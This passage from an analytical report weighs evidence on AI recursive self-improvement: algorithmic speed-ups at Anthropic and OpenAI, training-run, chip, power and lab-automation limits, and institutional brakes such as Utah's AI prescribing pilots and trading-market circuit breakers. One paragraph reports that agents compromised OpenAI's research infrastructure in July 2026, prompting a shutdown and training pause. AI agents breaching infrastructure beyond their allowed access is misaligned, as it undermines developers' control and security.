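Cotra notes that capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms, and that growth in compute did not speed up. If each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, doubling the total from two to four requires three units from algorithms. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra assumes that algorithmic progress has become two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes experimental compute as well as labour. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. Researchers also use up the easy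 ideas sooner when progress is faster, which raises Cotra's estimate of the increase in labour to about ten times.

The striking agreement with the staff's figure of 12 is weak confirmation, because the calculation assumes that AI caused the doubling and nobody has measured how much labour matters compared with compute. If labour has a weight of one third instead of one half, as its share of costs might suggest, the required gain per researcher is the cube of the speed-up instead of its square, or 8 to 27 times.

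### Where the loops now wait

Anthropic itself identifies code review as the delay. If an engineer spent four hours a week reading colleagues' code in 2024, reading 8 times as much at the same speed would take 32 hours a week. Reading 45 times as much would take 180 hours, but a week has only 168, so people at Anthropic cannot still be checking all new code as they once did.

Anthropic has given part of its code review to Claude, which now reads every proposed change before it can merge. When Anthropic tried this automatic reviewer on old code, it found that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Skilled engineers had let those bugs through, so the tool clearly adds something to human review, though whether it could replace human reviewers is less clear. When METR had an agent attempt a few of the tasks from its 2025 trial, the code often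 passed every test but very rarely passed human inspection. Claude's code has improved since then, and many staff at Anthropic now consider it about as good as human code.

People also still choose what to try. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more. Anthropic now has many more ideas, tools and proposals than it can pursue, so people have to choose among them, and a bad choice wastes computing power as well as time.

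Agents do little high-level planning so far. At OpenAI, it makes up a minimal share of the text that agents produce, though this is weak evidence because deciding what to study next takes far fewer words than writing the code to study it. METR's tests provide more direct evidence. When METR asked models to design new ways of evaluating AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

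Researchers also have to wait for chips. An experiment that now takes an afternoon to set up may still need days to run, and OpenAI expects compute to matter more as other delays shrink. METR's findings count against the tightest version of this limit. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between labour and compute, even unlimited labour could at most double research output, but Cotra's figures imply at least a doubling. If AI labour caused that increase, either compute is easier to replace than an elasticity of 0.5 implies, or agents have also learned to get more out of each experiment.

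Safety problems can stop the loop. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then paused reinforcement learning, one stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In August it restricted work on its Astra model, and the number of chips in use for that class of model fell by 59% in a week. But researchers moved to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop. A delay to one model may therefore delay the company's research as a whole much less.

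### Lambert's case for losses at every turn

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models, argued in March 2026 that these delays and losses are normal in AI development. Recursive self-improvement needs a closed loop in which each model brings a bigger improvement than the last and nothing is lost along the way. Lambert expects friction to undermine all of these conditions. He calls the result "lossy self-improvement", in which models become central to building their successors but progress is closer to linear than exponential.

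One of Lambert's reasons is that agents improve single scores, while good researchers make many ideas work together. In post-training, for example, more than 90% of the difficulty lies in gaining the last 1% to 3% of performance without making the model worse at something else. A model can also predict text more accurately without becoming more useful. Getting better at certain tasks doesn't necessarily make a model better at designing experiments, the skill the loop depends on.

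Lambert also expects more repetition as companies add more agents to a problem. METR saw similar repetition when one agent produced hundreds of combinations of the same few settings. Lambert's expectation rests on what Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen called the "complexity brake", the idea that the more scientists learn about intelligence, the harder further progress becomes.

Anthropic, by contrast, holds that breakthroughs such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is already good at that. Even if Claude never learns to choose problems well, people who spend their time choosing them can direct far more work than before. This is a good answer to the claim that a lack of judgment will stop progress, but it does not address Lambert's point that fixing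 one thing can break another when developers combine many improvements in one model.

Cotra goes further and expects the gains to compound. Better models would speed up researchers more, which would bring still better models sooner. A simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But Cotra's calculation also contains a version of the complexity brake. Easier ideas run out faster at the new pace, so AI's help has to keep growing just to hold progress at twice the old rate.

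The doubling METR found is some evidence against Lambert's argument but does not refute it. Lambert expected a year or more of rapid progress, and METR measured well-specified tasks, where Lambert expects agents to do best. A year of data is also too little to tell whether the line has become steeper or is starting to curve upwards. The pace should settle at around twice the old rate or fall back if Lambert is right, but should soon be well above twice the old rate if Cotra is right.

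### One company and many causes

During the year that METR studied, Anthropic hired more people, added chips and adopted several new models. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the acceleration, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of it came from AI. Because these changes happened together, a before-and-after comparison cannot show how much each contributed. METR's 80% is a considered judgment about their relative contributions rather than a measurement.

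A company could measure how much a new internal model helps its research by giving a randomly chosen half of its research teams access a month early and comparing what the teams achieve. The difference would be due to the model, since hiring and chips would affect both halves alike. However, teams share code and results, so some of the benefit would reach those without access, and a company in a race may not want to hold back half of its researchers. A month may also be too short for large improvements to appear.

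Interruptions offer an easier test. OpenAI knows the exact dates on which it restricted its agents and models in July and August. If research slowed sharply when people lost an agent but kept their compute, that would be evidence of how much the agent had contributed. The test only works if the restrictions affected the agents alone, though, and the July restrictions also cut the compute available for training.

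Comparing companies would help rule out causes specific to one company, such as a slow year or a hiring spree. OpenAI's November post includes the company's own version of the capabilities index. If the trend bends at several companies, each time soon after staff get a much better coding agent, AI becomes a more convincing explanation than anything that happened only at Anthropic. But the companies would have to calculate their indexes in the same way and publish scores for both their internal models and the ones they sell.

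## Evidence on physical limits

Better AI agents can speed up a company's research, but the company still has to wait for chips to finish a calculation, for chemicals to react and for builders to connect a power line. These waits vary enormously in length, and better software could shorten some of them much more than others.

### Six delays, from a network signal to a chip factory

| Delay | Example | Length | What better software could change |
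|---|---|---|---|
| Network round trip | London to New York and back on the fastest commercial cable | 0.06 seconds | The number of trips, but not their speed |
| Robot movement | One action in Figure's Helix 02 demonstration | 4 seconds | Pauses and failed attempts, but not the strength of the motors |
| Laboratory assay | Making a test protein outside living cells | 20 hours | The planning before and after the reaction, but not the reaction |
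| Training run | GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model | 90 to 165 days | Most of the delay |
| New data centre with grid connection | A typical large site | 2 to 3 years, or longer where the grid is slow | A little of the wait for power |
| New chip factory | TSMC's first factory in Arizona | 3.5 years | Almost nothing |

The longest of these delays is nearly two billion times the shortest. The delay on the best Atlantic cable is already close to the 0.053 seconds that a perfectly straight fibre would need. A system can still save time by sending a hundred requests together, or by running a copy of itself in the same building as the data it needs.

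The data centre figure comes from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. Builders can finish sooner if they already have a building and a source of power. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI installed 100,000 chips in a former factory in Memphis in 122 days, partly by bringing in gas-powered generators. Elsewhere, waiting for equipment can take longer than construction. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) plots the main bottlenecks on a scale that runs to six years. They include gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines.

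Chip factories are even harder to speed up. The Taiwanese chip maker TSMC began building in Arizona in April 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024. A finished factory still takes around three months to turn a blank wafer into working chips, because each wafer goes through hundreds of steps, one after another.

### How often a new generation can appear

The training run matters most for self-improvement, because a new model cannot help design its successor until its own training ends. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 chips, probably from May to September 2024. A company that did such runs back to back would get two to four generations a year. But OpenAI did not release GPT-4.5 until February 2025, about five months after the run probably ended, so it took about nine months to go from the start of training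 to release.

Starting one training run before the last one ends does not shorten the loop. Suppose each run takes four months and a new one starts every month. A new model then arrives every month, but the one that arrives in April began training in December, so the models that arrived in January, February and March came too late to help design it.

The length of a run is

T = C / (N × s × u)

where C is the number of calculations the run requires, N is the number of chips, s is the top speed of each chip and u is the share of that speed the software achieves. Software can reduce C and raise u. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that u is usually between 15% and 35% in pretraining and no more than about 20% in reinforcement learning. Raising u from 25% to 50% would cut a 120-day run to 60 days. An algorithm that needed a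 third as many calculations would then cut it to 20.

Adding chips also shortens a run, but only up to a point. Training updates the weights many times in sequence, and each update starts from the result of the one before. A run of 500,000 updates at ten seconds each takes 58 days. More chips can share the work within each update, but they then spend more of their time exchanging results. Anthropic lists the bandwidth of the connections between chips, chip production and the growth of power grids among the possible limits on AI progress.

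Companies can also improve a model without repeating the longest stage. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's early reasoning models, which built on existing models, needed between 1% and 30% of the original compute for the extra training. If the original run took 120 days, the extra training would take between about one and 36 days on the same chips at the same efficiency.

Companies also choose the length of a training run partly for business reasons. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 because a larger run would have taken longer and the company was under strong market pressure. A self-improvement loop that works through post-training could therefore complete a cycle every few weeks, while one that needs a new base model each time would take months with today's methods.

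### What AI research itself consumes

Final training runs take a lot of time but only a small part of the research budget. Denain and Wu compared OpenAI with two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

| Company | Period | Spending on research compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
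| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The other 90% or so of OpenAI's spending went to experiments, broadly defined to include generating training data and training models the company never released.

The OpenAI figure is based on documents that investors saw in September 2024, so it includes a forecast for the last three months of the year. The documents spread $1 billion a year of research compute costs over "multiple years", which Epoch AI takes to mean two, for a total of $2 billion. If the period were three years, the share for final runs would be 8%.

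These are shares of spending, not of calculations. Chips do less useful work per dollar in experiments than in final runs because they sit idle between trials, after failed jobs and while researchers look for bugs. If final runs used chips twice as efficiently as experiments did, the 9.6% of spending that OpenAI put into final runs would have bought about 17.5% of the calculations.

An agent that makes experiments cheaper can free much more compute than one that makes the final run cheaper. Halving the cost of everything except final runs would free about 45% of OpenAI's 2024 research budget, while halving the cost of final runs would free about 5%. Some of this saving needs no new algorithm. For example, an agent can recover hours of chip time by noticing and restarting a job that fails overnight.

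The differences between companies also offer some evidence on how far knowledge can replace experiment, though three companies are too few to settle the question. A company that learns from its rivals which ideas work should need fewer trials, so it should spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's higher share also depends on its video models. Without the cost of training them, Denain and Wu's estimate falls to about 12%.

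### The supply of chips

So far, AI companies have run more experiments each year partly because they have had many more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total computing capacity of the world's AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. A company with a constant share of this capacity could run 3.3 times as many experiments each year without improving its software.

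More recent data suggest slower growth. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Total capacity can grow faster than the additions for a while, but if they keep growing 2.5-fold a year, its growth will gradually slow to the same rate.

A single company's AI compute can grow faster than the world's total if the company takes a larger share. The leading developers use only a minority of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, and OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. Companies can also rent compute, as Anthropic and Google do from SpaceX, according to Epoch AI. Signing a rental contract is much quicker than building a data centre, but it moves chips between users without adding any. A company that already used a fifth of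 the world's chips could grow at most fivefold this way.

Shortages of high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging limit how many AI chips manufacturers can add. High-bandwidth memory is made of stacked memory chips that supply data very quickly, and advanced packaging joins the processor and its memory into one unit. AI processors need both, so making more processors would not solve the problem. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (IEA, April 2026) predicts that the memory shortage will last until at least the end of 2027.

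### The supply of power

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. The IEA's annual outlook, published in November 2026, projects about 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, which is growth of about 16% a year (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). The agency's April projection was slightly lower, at 950 terawatt-hours.

Electricity use at data centres built for AI rose by 50% in 2025, and in April the IEA expected it to triple by 2030. Tripling in five years means growth of about 25% a year. If chips also did 40% more calculations per unit of electricity each year, which is roughly their recent rate of improvement, total AI computing would grow about 1.75-fold a year, well below the recent 2.5-fold or 3.3-fold. Either growth in computing is about to slow a lot, or the IEA's projection is too low, or chips will have to become more efficient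 much faster than before.

Kauf's presentation attributes the modest near-term outlook to bottlenecks in the supply of energy and technology, not to a lack of demand. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, identifies power grids rather than AI chips as the bottleneck, and reports that 93 large AI sites have a planned capacity of around 50 gigawatts. That is roughly Britain's peak demand, according to 东方财富网's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Running at full power all year, these sites would use about 438 terawatt-hours, almost as much as all data centres used in 2025. In some of the main growth markets, the planned projects would need more power than the whole region now uses at its peak.

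Data centre construction is continuing, although developers will not complete every project and local opposition may stop some. The record for the power capacity of a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

Some American developers are trying to avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating electricity from gas on site, but this may not be much faster. The IEA calculates that a site needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its demand to keep the supply reliable, and gas turbines are in short supply. By April, developers had started clearing land or building at only about a fifth of these projects.

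Software could help more with the timing of demand. The IEA suggests that grid operators could connect data centres sooner if the centres agree to use less power when supply is tight. Training runs and experiments suit this arrangement because a computer can save its progress and continue later. If a site could connect a year earlier by agreeing to pause for 100 hours a year, it would gain an extra year of computing and lose about 1% of its computing each year. A system that controls its own workload could make such an agreement easier to keep, but the grid operator still has to offer it.

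### Can robots close the loop in a laboratory?

Automated laboratories are the best test of how quickly an AI system can learn from physical experiments. In the largest recent example, OpenAI connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The aim was to reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of cell parts instead of in living cells.

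Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe a loop in which GPT-5 designs mixtures to test on plastic plates. Each plate has 384 small wells and tests up to 78 mixtures, with four copies of each. A program rejects any design that the robots could not carry out. The robots then combine the ingredients, leave them to react for about 20 hours and measure how brightly each well glows, since the test protein is fluorescent. GPT-5 writes notes on the results and designs the next round.

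The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698. Yield per litre rose by 27%. The system took six rounds and six months, and people made important changes along the way.

| Round | Plates | Main changes that people made |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | Altered some ingredients so that the robots could dispense them more accurately |
| 2 | 32 | None reported |
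| 3 | 64 | Began adding ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 4 | 48 | Improved the DNA and cell extract, and gave GPT-5 internet access, analysis tools and the paper describing the previous record |
| 5 | 62 | None reported |
| 6 | 128 | Adopted a scoring rubric |

Smith and colleagues count 29,527 different mixtures on these 480 plates, or about 4,900 per round. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports more than 36,000 mixtures and 580 plates.

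Results improved sharply in the fourth round, just after people had changed the materials, tools and information available to GPT-5, so it is hard to know how much of the gain came from the model's own reasoning. People also prepared the ingredients, loaded and unloaded the machines and fixed problems with the procedure. But GPT-5 did contribute to its own measurements by noting early on that copies of the same mixture gave very different results, with a typical spread of more than 40% of the average. After staff changed the ingredients, the median spread on a plate was 17%.

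The six rounds took six months, or about 30 days each, and the 20-hour reaction was less than 3% of that time. Even the last three rounds, which OpenAI says took two months, averaged about 20 days each. If the laboratory could prepare, run and analyse a round in 24 hours, it could finish six rounds in a week. Reaching that speed would mostly require more robots, more staff and ready supplies, because GPT-5 presumably needed much less than a month to design each round. Busy periods at the shared laboratory sometimes made the reactions run longer than planned.

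Fast tests were also an imperfect guide to the result that mattered. The record came from two-millilitre tubes, which people tested by hand and which let in more oxygen than the robots' tiny wells. Of the six best mixtures, the one that did best in the wells made 0.78 grams per litre there and 2.77 in tubes. The cheapest made only 0.29 in the wells but 3.04 in tubes. AI researchers face the same problem when they test ideas on small models before using them on large ones.

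Other laboratories have had shorter cycles. In 2025 a group at the University of Illinois described a system that redesigned two enzymes in four rounds over four weeks. One enzyme became 26 times as active at neutral pH, and the other 16 times as active in its target reaction. The system tested fewer than 500 variants of each enzyme, so a faster loop does not always need thousands of trials. People still chose the enzymes and decided how to score them.

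Researchers can also redesign experiments to reduce waiting. A 2025 system at North Carolina State University mixes chemicals as they flow through a narrow channel and takes a reading every half second, instead of waiting for each reaction to finish. The group reported collecting at least ten times as much data in the same time. The method suits fast reactions that sensors can follow, but it would not help much with slow processes such as cell growth.

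An older dispute shows that measurement can fail even when the robots work. In 2023 the A-Lab in Berkeley reported that it had made 41 of 58 predicted new materials in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and other chemists re-examined the data and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. They argued that in many cases the software had mistaken a known compound with randomly mixed atoms for a new one with an orderly structure. A system that used those results to plan further experiments would have been relying on errors.

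Robots can therefore run a physical loop with much less human work than before, but the cycles are still long. Karpathy's autoresearch agent got a result from each training trial in about five minutes, while the Ginkgo laboratory took about 8,600 times as long to complete a round. Each round tested thousands of mixtures at once, which makes up for some of the difference. But GPT-5 had only five chances to learn from one round before designing the next.

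### Gains on chips that already exist

Eth and Davidson describe a software intelligence explosion, which is one reply to the argument from physical limits because it needs no new construction. A company can deploy a new algorithm on all its chips within days, while a new data centre takes years to build and adds capacity in only one place.

Past growth rates partly support this reply. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year while computing capacity grows 3.3-fold, software accounts for nearly half of the combined growth, measured in doublings. If efficiency grows tenfold each year, as the higher estimate has it, software accounts for about two thirds.

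The IEA reports that the electricity needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. Some of this came from better chips, which people had to make and install, so the figure overstates what software alone can do. Users have also used much of the saving for harder work. A task done by an AI agent can use hundreds or thousands of times as much electricity as a simple text answer, and total demand has kept rising.

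Software improved this quickly while companies were also adding chips and staff, which weakens the reply. If efficiency kept tripling each year, it would rise 27-fold in three years, about the time it takes to build a data centre. If staff and chips stopped growing, it would rise only about eightfold over the same period, based on the feedback of 0.6 calculated earlier from Cunningham and colleagues' figures, though that would still be a very large gain without any construction.

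The supply of new chips is also unlikely to stop, because factories and data centres begun years ago will keep adding capacity even if new projects face long delays. A shortage of power or memory would therefore do little to prevent a year-long burst of software progress, though it could limit one that needed ten times as many chips to continue.

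## Evidence on institutional limits

A company with enough chips and power may still have to wait for other people to agree. A town has to allow a data centre, a regulator has to license a medical product, and customers have to trust a service before they rely on it. These waits come from human decisions, so people can shorten them, but faster chips and better algorithms do not automatically do so.

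### The "normal technology" argument

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, makes the best-known case that institutions determine how fast AI spreads. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform the economy. By "normal" they mean that AI will spread as earlier general-purpose technologies did, not that its effects will be small.

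They divide the path from laboratory to society into stages with separate speed limits, which Narayanan listed in slides for a World Bank conference.

| Stage | What happens | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers find new AI methods | They crowd around popular ideas |
| Innovation | Companies turn methods into products | A product that usually works may not be reliable enough |
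| Early adoption | People begin to use the products | Learning takes time, and so do checks for safety |
| Adaptation | Organisations, laws and customs change | Many people have to agree |

The electrification of factories illustrates the last stage. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity. The large gains came after owners redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers.

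Narayanan and Kapoor also compare two learning loops. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, played chess against itself and within a few hours was better than any person. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data for improving the software. That loop took more than two decades because safety limited how far each round could go beyond the last.

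Some of this caution is justified. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis, so the test data contained part of the answer. A system that improved itself against those internal scores would have become better at identifying patients whom doctors were already treating, rather than at predicting sepsis.

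Narayanan and Kapoor applied the argument to self-improvement in a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They wrote that many limits on AI lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by redesigning itself. In medicine, these include malpractice liability, professional codes and device regulation. But they conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if someone achieves recursive self-improvement. Narayanan (2026) expressed a similar reservation in a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, while arguing that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

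Anthropic, which expects much faster progress in AI itself, accepts much of this. It applies Amdahl's law to society as well as to its own staff. Anthropic writes that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use or bring forward an election scheduled by a constitution. For most people, bottlenecks would still set the pace of change even if the laboratory ran as fast as its computers allowed. The two sides therefore disagree less about these limits than about how much can happen inside the laboratory in the meantime.

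### What firms report

In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives had seen no effect on employment or productivity over three years.

More than two thirds of the executives regularly used AI themselves, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Even if they did three hours of ordinary work in that time, they would gain less than 4% in a 40-hour week, which few firms could distinguish from everything else that affects their results. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. Employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%.

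These figures are already somewhat old. According to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, the executives answered between November 2025 and January 2026, so the three years they looked back on included 2023, when chatbots were new and coding agents hardly existed. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) published a later survey of 734 executives in May. They describe adoption as widespread but shallow, with most firms mainly buying subscriptions. The typical firm had invested little in new equipment to go with AI, unlike in earlier waves of technology.

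Baslandze and colleagues think productivity gains are probably arriving before the revenue that would make them visible, which fits the history of electrification. But the surveys are equally consistent with AI not yet being very useful for most of the work these firms do. A survey of results cannot show whether institutions are holding back a good tool or the tool still falls short.

The surveys also do not measure the loop inside an AI company. A bank that takes five years to reorganise its back office does not directly delay experiments at Anthropic or OpenAI, but it buys less AI, which later leaves those companies with less money for chips.

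### Permission to build

Local opposition to data centres affects AI companies more directly, because it limits where they can put their chips. Fortune's *Communities are blocking billions in data centers* (2026) reports that US project cancellations rose from six in 2024 to 25 in 2025, and that developers cancelled more than 20 in the first quarter of 2026.

Counts that include delays are much higher. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) found that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects in that quarter, worth about $130 billion. State legislators also took up the issue, filing more than 300 bills on data centres in the first six weeks of the year. Proposals for a statewide moratorium appeared in 14 states, and Maine came within one House vote of adopting one.

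Gizmodo's *Data center project cancellations quadrupled in 2025 as locals fight back* cites a count by the news site Heatmap of 770 planned US data center projects. Residents or activists were contesting at least 99 of them, or about 13%. If developers cancelled 20 of the 770 every quarter, about 10% would be gone in a year. That would raise costs and push some building elsewhere, but it would not stop growth in computing.

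A refusal is not always final. Residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre, and construction began weeks later. TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* reports that AI firms have begun to sue over local blocks. But a lawsuit takes time even when the developer wins, and that delay adds to any wait for a grid connection.

### An approval process that loosens in steps

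Regulators can shorten a wait without giving up all control. On October 5, 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions. Sunil (2026) reports in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* that the pilot will run for a year and covers only treatments applied to the skin.

*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a pilot in which oversight loosens in three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect. For patients 101 to 500, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample. In the terms used for AI research, Utah moves from a human in the loop to a human on the loop.

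Suppose the AI takes five minutes per patient, a physician's approval takes another four hours, and 20 new patients sign up each day. The first stage would last five days, and every patient would wait just over four hours. From the sixth day the wait would be five minutes, almost 50 times shorter. Physicians would continue their reviews for another 20 days, but patients would not have to wait for them.

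How much a physician can learn in each stage depends on how many patients are reviewed. A statistical rule of thumb is that if reviewers find no serious errors among n patients, they can be 95% confident that the true rate of serious errors is below about 3/n. For comparison, Utah's earlier pilot with the company Doctronic lets an AI renew prescriptions for 192 drugs that treat chronic conditions, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards.

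| Pilot | Patients reviewed so far, with no serious errors | Error rate that reviewers could still have missed |
|---|---|---|
| New acne prescriptions | 100 | 3% |
| New acne prescriptions | 500 | 0.6% |
| Renewals | 250 | 1.2% |
| Renewals | 1,250 | 0.24% |

It makes sense to demand more evidence for the renewals, since a mistake with a heart or diabetes drug can do far more harm than a mistake with an acne cream.

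The stages depend on the number of patients rather than on time. Acne creams usually need several weeks to work. If that takes six weeks, an AI seeing 20 patients a day will have treated 840 people before anyone knows how the first one fared. By then the physicians will have moved on to weekly samples. They can judge early whether a prescription looks sensible, but not whether it helped.

This method would be even harder to apply to a self-improving system, because a good record is evidence about the version that produced it. Suppose the company changed its AI every week. If the state restarted the count each time, the system would spend five days out of seven waiting for approvals. If the state let the count continue, patients would be relying on a record that belonged partly to older versions. The state could compromise by restarting the count only for changes above a certain size, but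 someone would then have to judge the size of each change.

Institutions also disagree among themselves. Utah's medical licensing board challenged the renewals pilot, arguing that the board was best placed to judge whether a refill meets the standard of care. The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that the state's Office of AI Policy refused to suspend the pilot and found that the system was operating safely. In its reply to the board, the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) called each such agreement a controlled test of safety and governance. Nine months after the pilot began, the state approved expanding it from renewals to new prescriptions, which is fast for medical regulation, though slow for software.

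Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue for more work of this kind. Critics of fast timelines often observe that clinical trials take years however quickly AI finds drugs. Kapoor and colleagues agree, but ask whether drug testing could be made faster too. If people reform institutions in this way, future delays will be shorter than those measured today.

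### When traders gave machines the whole loop

Financial markets are the clearest historical case of institutions letting machines observe, decide and act without human approval. Two failures show how quickly this can go wrong and how regulators responded.

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. Two federal regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the events in a joint report that September.

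| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | An investment firm's program starts to sell 75,000 stock-index futures, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The price of the futures falls by about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-speed trading programs trade more than 27,000 contracts, largely with one another |
| 2:45:28 | An automatic rule at the futures exchange pauses trading for five seconds |
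| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon begins to recover |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are trading near their earlier prices again |

The selling program set its pace by the amount of trading in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. Volume was a poor measure to follow because it rose as high-speed programs passed contracts back and forth, which made the selling program sell faster. It finished in about 20 minutes, while the same firm had once needed more than five hours to sell that many contracts using both human traders and software. Researchers still dispute how much of the crash this sale caused.

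Regulators already had a rule, introduced after the 1987 crash, for halting the whole stock market if the Dow Jones index fell 10%. The index fell a little over 9%, so the rule did not apply. The five-second pause helped because no one had to decide to impose it.

Before the market opened on August 1, 2012, a technician at Knight Capital, a large US stock trader, had copied new software to seven of the firm's eight order-routing servers but missed the last one. An instruction meant for the new software activated old, unused code on the eighth server, which kept sending orders to the market after the customers' orders had been filled. In about 45 minutes, a long time by machine standards, 212 customer orders led to about four million trades. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute, and outside investors had to rescue it.

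Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the firm did not treat such messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. When staff tried to fix the problem, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which spread the fault to those servers. Their intervention was late and wrong because they had to diagnose an unfamiliar fault while losses mounted.

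Regulators did not respond by making people approve each trade again. They added limits that work at machine speed:

- From June 2010, exchanges paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes.
- A rule that the SEC adopted in November 2010 required brokers to check orders automatically against risk limits before sending them. Knight broke this rule, and the SEC fined it $12 million.
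- From 2013, price bands blocked trades too far from a share's recent average. The fall that halts the whole market also dropped from 10% to 7%, measured on a broader index.

The new market-wide rule halted trading four times in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. But halts have side effects. The more than 1,200 halts on August 24, 2015 made it harder for traders to work out what some funds were worth. Halts based on price also miss some faults. Knight was trading wrongly in 154 stocks, and only 37 of them moved by more than 10%.

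Trading is unusually well suited to such controls. All orders pass through a few exchanges, prices are easy to measure, and exchanges can cancel bad trades, as they did with more than 20,000 after the 2010 crash. An AI company has no equivalent of an exchange through which all its agents' actions pass, and some of those actions may be impossible to undo.

### Attackers need no approval

The problem in computer security is that institutions slow only the defenders. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in important software within weeks, and that the bottleneck in defence is now repairing flaws rather than finding them.

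Repairing a software flaw involves more people than discovering it. The software's maintainers have to confirm the flaw, write a fix, check that it breaks nothing else and release it. Every organisation that uses the software must then install the fix, which may mean taking a hospital or factory system out of service. If a team can repair 20 flaws a month and AI raises the number of reports from 15 to 60 a month, the backlog grows by 40 a month and reaches 480 after a year. A new report at the back of the queue would then wait two years. The team can deal with the most dangerous flaws first, and AI can write many of the fixes, but a hospital would still have to agree to interrupt its service.

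Attackers skip all of these steps. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but used no new methods, and the agency believed that good security practice would prevent nearly all of them. So defenders mostly know what to do, but their organisations don't do it quickly enough.

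This contradicts Narayanan and Kapoor less than it might seem to. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they separate their case for slow economic effects from their view of misuse, and they don't expect slow adoption to hold back attackers. They want governments to invest heavily in resilience, meaning many separate defences, because a policy of keeping powerful AI out of the wrong hands depends on a single barrier. But building those defences also takes institutional effort and is subject to the same delays.

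### Where consent matters, and where it doesn't

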